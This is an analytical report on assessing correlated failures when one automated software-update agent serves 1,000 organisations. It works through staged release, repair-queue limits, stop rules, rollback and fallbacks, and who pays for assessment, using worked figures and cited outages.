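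A dental practice assesses the agent for its own use. A part-time technician currently installs each update about 30 days after release. Until then, attackers can exploit the flaw it fixes, and the chance of a breach is 0.1 per cent each day, or about 3 per cent over the 30 days. The agent installs updates within an hour, which almost removes that risk. However, 1 update in 100 is faulty and takes the practice offline. The technician seldom has this problem because suppliers withdraw faulty updates within the month.

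If an outage and a breach are equally bad, the agent cuts the risk per update from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The practice approves it, and so do the other 999 organisations after making the same calculation.

Each organisation is right about its own risk, and the total also looks good, with 10 expected outages per update instead of 30 breaches. But a faulty file affects every organisation, so the 10 is an average over 99 updates that cause no outages and one that takes all 1,000 offline.

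### Screening questions

A procedure for finding such effects starts with a count and four questions.

| Question | Answer for the update agent |
|---|---|
| How many copies are there? | 1,000 organisations, a number that the operator knows and its customers do not |
| What happens if they all act at once? | 1,000 organisations restart their computers in the same hour, and one faulty file takes them all offline |
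| What do they share? | The update file, the AI model that decides which updates are urgent, and one repair team |
| Who will react? | Attackers, who can study an update to find the flaw it fixes, and staff, who stop checking updates themselves |
| What accumulates? | Postponed restarts, and a gradual loss of the skill to install updates by hand |

The shared repair team makes one mass outage worse than 1,000 separate ones. If the team can repair 100 organisations a day, an organisation that fails alone is back within a day. When all 1,000 fail together, the last one waits ten days and the average wait is 5.5 days.

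### Estimating the sizes

The operator could release each update to 50 organisations first, wait two days, and then release it to the other 950. Suppose the wait catches 90 per cent of faults. Then 0.9 per cent of updates take down 50 organisations, and 0.1 per cent take down all 1,000:

0.009 × 50 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.45 expected outages

Releasing to everyone at once gives 10. The chance of total failure also falls, from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

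Waiting prevents 8.55 outages on average, but it leaves 950 organisations exposed for two more days, or 1,900 organisation-days. If outages and breaches count equally, waiting is worse on average once an exposed organisation's daily chance of a breach exceeds 8.55 ÷ 1,900, or about 0.45 per cent.

That threshold comes from comparing only two plans. The next table adds a third, a six-hour wait that catches 60 per cent of faults, and gives the expected total of outages and breaches for each plan.

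| Release plan | Chance that all 1,000 fail | Daily breach chance 0.1% | Daily breach chance 1% | Daily breach chance 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 first, then six hours' wait | 0.4% | 4.5 | 6.7 | 11.4 |
| 50 first, then two days' wait | 0.1% | 3.4 | 20.5 | 58.5 |

Each plan is the best in one column, so the operator needs a rule for choosing the delay rather than one fixed delay.

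The answer also depends on how the operator counts harm. Including the repair queue raises the harm from a mass outage from 1,000 to 5,500 organisation-days. If a breach is as bad as one day offline, this raises the threshold for the two-day wait from 0.45 to about 2.6 per cent. If a breach is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.26 per cent.

Published figures give only indirect evidence about the daily chance of a breach. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 495 flaws newly confirmed as exploited in the first half of 2026, equal to about 1.4 per cent of the flaws published in that time. Suppose attackers use 1.4 per cent of all flaws, and each of those flaws gives them a 5 per cent chance per day of breaching any exposed organisation. The average daily chance across all flaws is then 0.07 per cent, low enough to make the two-day wait the better choice.

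But attackers were already using 23 per cent of those 495 flaws by the day of publication, and for such flaws two days may be too long. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* cites a Google figure for 2025, a mean time to exploitation of minus seven days, whereas VulnCheck's median is 80 days after publication. The two figures are hard to compare because VulnCheck's sample includes flaws more than four years old, and a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull a mean below zero.

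Long delays are dangerous. Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, studied attacks by skilled groups on five common Windows products between 2008 and 2020. Compared with updating immediately, waiting a month multiplied the odds of a successful attack by 4.9, and waiting three months multiplied them by 9.1. The dental practice was therefore right to want something faster than its technician, though this evidence doesn't show whether two days is too long.

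A US government rule offers one way to choose. In June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer the rest. Agencies ask whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether the flaw gives them total control. If all four answers are yes, the agency has three days to fix it. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". The two-day plan would meet the three-day deadline, with a day left to update the other 950 organisations.

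### Choosing a method

The operator needs a dependency map to show what the organisations share, a queue calculation for the repair team, and an occasional drill to find out who can still install an update by hand. The table rates the main methods against the four mechanisms. The ratings are judgements based on the studies described so far, and they assume the assessor looks at the whole group where the method allows it.

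| Method | Same signal | Shared dependency | Spread through load | Slow accumulation | Data needed | When | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk matrix or FMEA | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | List of parts and failures | Before launch | Takes one event at a time |
| HAZOP | Some | Weak | Some | Weak | Design and a group of specialists | Before launch | Anything outside the design under review |
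| Fault tree with beta factor | Some | Strong | Weak | None | Failure records | Before launch, better after years of use | Harm from parts that work as designed |
| STPA | Strong | Some | Some | Weak | Diagram of who controls what | Before launch | Anything missing from the diagram |
| Futures Wheel | Weak | Some | Weak | Some | Description of the change | Before launch | Sizes and probabilities |
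| Mathematical model | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some | A few rules and rates | Before or after launch | False assumptions, such as independence |
| Experiment or simulation | Strong | Some | Some | Weak | Working copies of the system | Before or after launch | Conditions the test leaves out |
| Dependency map | Weak | Strong | Some | None | Suppliers and their suppliers | Before or after launch | Unrecorded links |
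| Stress test | Some | Strong | Strong | Weak | Dependency map and spare capacity | Before launch, then regularly | Shocks nobody chose |
| Incident investigation | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak | Logs and interviews | After a failure | How often the failure occurs |
| Field study | Some | Weak | Weak | Strong | Records and a comparison group | Months or years after launch | Rare disasters |
| Environmental accounting | None | None | None | Strong | Resource use and changes in demand | Before or after launch | Sudden surges |

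The standard methods at the top are still useful for checking one organisation's installation, for example whether the agent has a working backup.

### Limits, monitoring and an owner

The operator's team can repair about 100 organisations in a day, which suggests a limit on the update rate. If most faults appear within two hours, then after the first stage the agent can update 50 organisations an hour. A fault that the first stage missed would usually affect about 100 organisations before the operator noticed. Updating the other 950 organisations would take 19 hours.

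The operator also needs a rule for when to stop the release. Suppose it stops if two or more of the first 50 organisations go offline. If ordinary problems take 1 organisation in 500 offline in any two days, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.5 per cent. The rule would catch a fault that affects 1 organisation in 10 97 per cent of the time, but a fault that affects 1 in 100 only 9 per cent of the time. Whether a wait catches 90 per cent of faults therefore depends on how large a share of organisations each fault affects.

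The agent may log a successful installation even if a hospital's booking system fails an hour later. Monitoring should therefore include reports from the organisations and the people they serve. One named person at the operator should have the authority to stop a release at any hour, because no customer can stop it for the others. That person should also repeat the assessment whenever the number of customers doubles.

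### How the remedies have worked

Several companies adopted staged release after an outage. CrowdStrike (2024) decided to start each release with a small group of systems after a faulty file caused its outage. Cloudflare already released software in stages, and after its outages in late 2025 it decided to release configuration changes the same way.

A staged release misses any fault that the early users do not trigger. In May 2025 Google released new code region by region, but the faulty part ran only after a policy change, according to the company's report (quoted in Willison, 2025). That change came two weeks later and caused an outage in many regions. Microsoft's defect of July 2026 also went undetected through several weeks of staged release. Releasing to fewer users at first reduces downtime but slows the discovery of defects, and *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning*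 (2022) says one policy is unlikely to suit every organisation.

Google's outage also showed the value of random delays. Parts of the service restarted together in one large region, which overloaded a shared database and prolonged the outage there, Cybersecurity News reported. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) quotes Google's admission that the service lacked a suitable "randomized exponential backoff", in which each program waits a random time before trying again, usually longer after each failure. Spreading 1,000 update requests randomly over eight hours reduces the load to about two a minute, but organisations wait four hours on average.

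Rate limits restrain automation that reacts too strongly. In October 2025, some of AWS's load balancers, which divide traffic among servers, had connection errors for more than eight and a half hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). InfoQ (2025) reports that AWS decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when servers fail their health checks. With such a limit, a load balancer could keep sending traffic to servers that really are broken.

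Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, argue that companies spend too much on preventing errors and too little on containing them. Their example is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They calculate the expected loss from a decision as:

chance of failure × chance that a failure causes harm × average size of the harm

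Staged release leaves the update agent's chance of a faulty update at 1 per cent but cuts the chance that such an update reaches a given organisation from 100 to 14.5 per cent. The formula makes that gain easy to see but, like an FMEA score, doesn't account for whether failures happen together. It also counts harm only when something fails, which would exclude most of San Francisco's robotaxis. Srivastava and Sah have not yet tested their framework on data.

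Rollback, which restores an earlier version, works best soon after a change. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) reports that engineers restored an earlier file and that core traffic was largely normal 3 hours and 10 minutes after the trouble began. Full recovery took over two and a half hours more, partly because returning traffic strained the network. Google had built an off-switch for its new code and applied the switch everywhere within 40 minutes, according to a timeline quoted in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough* (Congdon, 2025).

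Rollback did not end Microsoft's outage, because the defect had been in place for months, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Rolling back a security update also reopens the flaw that the update closed.

Microsoft also had some diversity, because it runs two independent gateway systems of different designs, according to ITPro, so that services can move between them. RBC-Ukraine's *Microsoft знайшла причину масштабного збою* (2026) reported that Teams and most other services did move during the outage, but the email service carried too much traffic. An alternative therefore needs enough spare capacity, which costs money while it stands idle. Diversity also has to cover the part that fails. If half of the 1,000 organisations bought a different agent, a faulty file would still take them all down, because both agents would install it.

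When a system cannot recover quickly, people have to do its work by hand. During Microsoft's outage, some British health staff turned to paper records, and some patients' operations were cancelled. Police forces that could not receive online crime reports asked people to ring the emergency services about urgent matters, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026). A manual fallback is slower, needs regular practice, and can overload telephone lines instead.

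### Who should pay for the assessment

If an assessment of the whole group costs £50,000, the operator can pay for it once, at £50 per organisation. Separate assessments would cost more in total and still miss the common failure, because the customers do not know about one another.

*Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023) argues that software builders should be liable for defects in their products but have shifted that liability to supposedly lazy users. Reed and colleagues also object to rules that make AI users liable for risks they can neither understand nor control.

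But a hospital knows better than any supplier which systems its patients cannot do without. If the supplier always paid, the hospital would have less reason to keep paper forms ready. Some builders, such as curl's, are also volunteers with little money. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible and give suppliers a share of the responsibility that reflects their knowledge and control. Contracts are one way to do this. British financial rules already require firms to secure disclosures from outsourcing suppliers, but Reed and colleagues expect suppliers of AI agents to resist such terms because the agents' behaviour is hard to predict.

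Insurance may cover only a small part of the losses from a systemic failure. Microsoft's outage caused an estimated $7 billion in losses, of which an estimated $300 million to $500 million was insured. If both estimates are roughly right, insurers would cover only 4 to 7 per cent of the total.

For the update agent, it is probably fairest for the operator to assess the whole group and for each organisation to pay for its own fallback. Where several operators share a supplier, a regulator may have to combine their information, as EU supervisors can with banks' registers.

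Staged release also distributes risk unevenly, because some organisations have to install the update first. Each of the first 50 has a 1 per cent chance of an outage. Each of the others has a 0.1 per cent chance of an outage and, if the daily chance of a breach is 0.1 per cent, a 0.2 per cent chance of a breach during the two-day wait. Every organisation would therefore rather wait. If all 1,000 independently chose a two-day delay, they would install the update on the same day and nobody would have tested it.

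The operator can rotate the first group so that each organisation goes first once in 20 updates. Over those 20 updates, each organisation's chance of an outage is about 3 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if every update goes to everyone at once.

### How far down the chain to look

If the operator has ten suppliers, each with ten suppliers of its own, the first three layers of suppliers contain 1,110 companies. Checking them all would be slow, and many would refuse to answer. The Supreme Court's reasons for limiting environmental reviews apply here, because an operator has little power over a distant supplier and little reliable information about it.

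However, an assessment that stops at direct suppliers is too narrow. During Microsoft's outage, OpenAI and Anthropic reported problems with their connections to Microsoft's services, according to Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026). A customer of either company could have been affected without buying anything from Microsoft.

CISA's order applies only to civilian federal agencies, but it requires them to check that their contractors' work allows the agencies to comply. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026. Contracts can extend a duty this way without requiring one assessor to examine the whole chain.

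The operator could use its repair limit to decide which suppliers to examine. It would examine a supplier, at any depth, if more than 100 of the 1,000 organisations rely on it, because its failure could create more repairs than the team can handle in a day. A supplier with fewer users can wait, unless they include a critical organisation such as a hospital. To apply this rule, the operator has to ask its customers which suppliers they use, and some will treat that information as confidential.

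### Whether screening costs more than it saves

Most of the cost of asking five questions about every small task comes from the follow-up. Suppose 1 automated task in 1,000 has a hidden systemic problem that would cost £1 million, and screening prevents half of those losses. Screening then saves an average of £500 per task. The questions take 15 minutes of staff time, which costs £15. If they flag 5 per cent of tasks for a £20,000 assessment, the follow-up adds £1,000 per task and screening loses money. If they flag 2 per cent, the total cost is £415 per task, which is less than the £500 saved.

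Assessments take less work when some of the answers are shared. Tenable, a security company, notes that CISA publishes the answers to three of its four questions for every catalogued flaw, so an agency only has to work out whether outsiders can reach its machine. An operator could similarly publish how many copies of its agent exist and what they share, leaving each customer to work out who would suffer if its own service stopped.

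Sorting can also save work. Di Tizio and colleagues found that a company could install only the updates that fixed publicly known flaws, 12 per cent of the total, without significantly changing its odds of being successfully attacked. If 1 in 100 updates is faulty, installing 12 instead of 100 cuts the chance of at least one faulty update from 63 to 11 per cent.

However, shared answers also create a shared dependency. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the newly exploited flaws against its own decoy machines, but only 12 of the 61 were in CISA's catalogue. VulnCheck sells competing information, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap. Even so, every agency that relied only on the catalogue could have deferred fixing the other 49.
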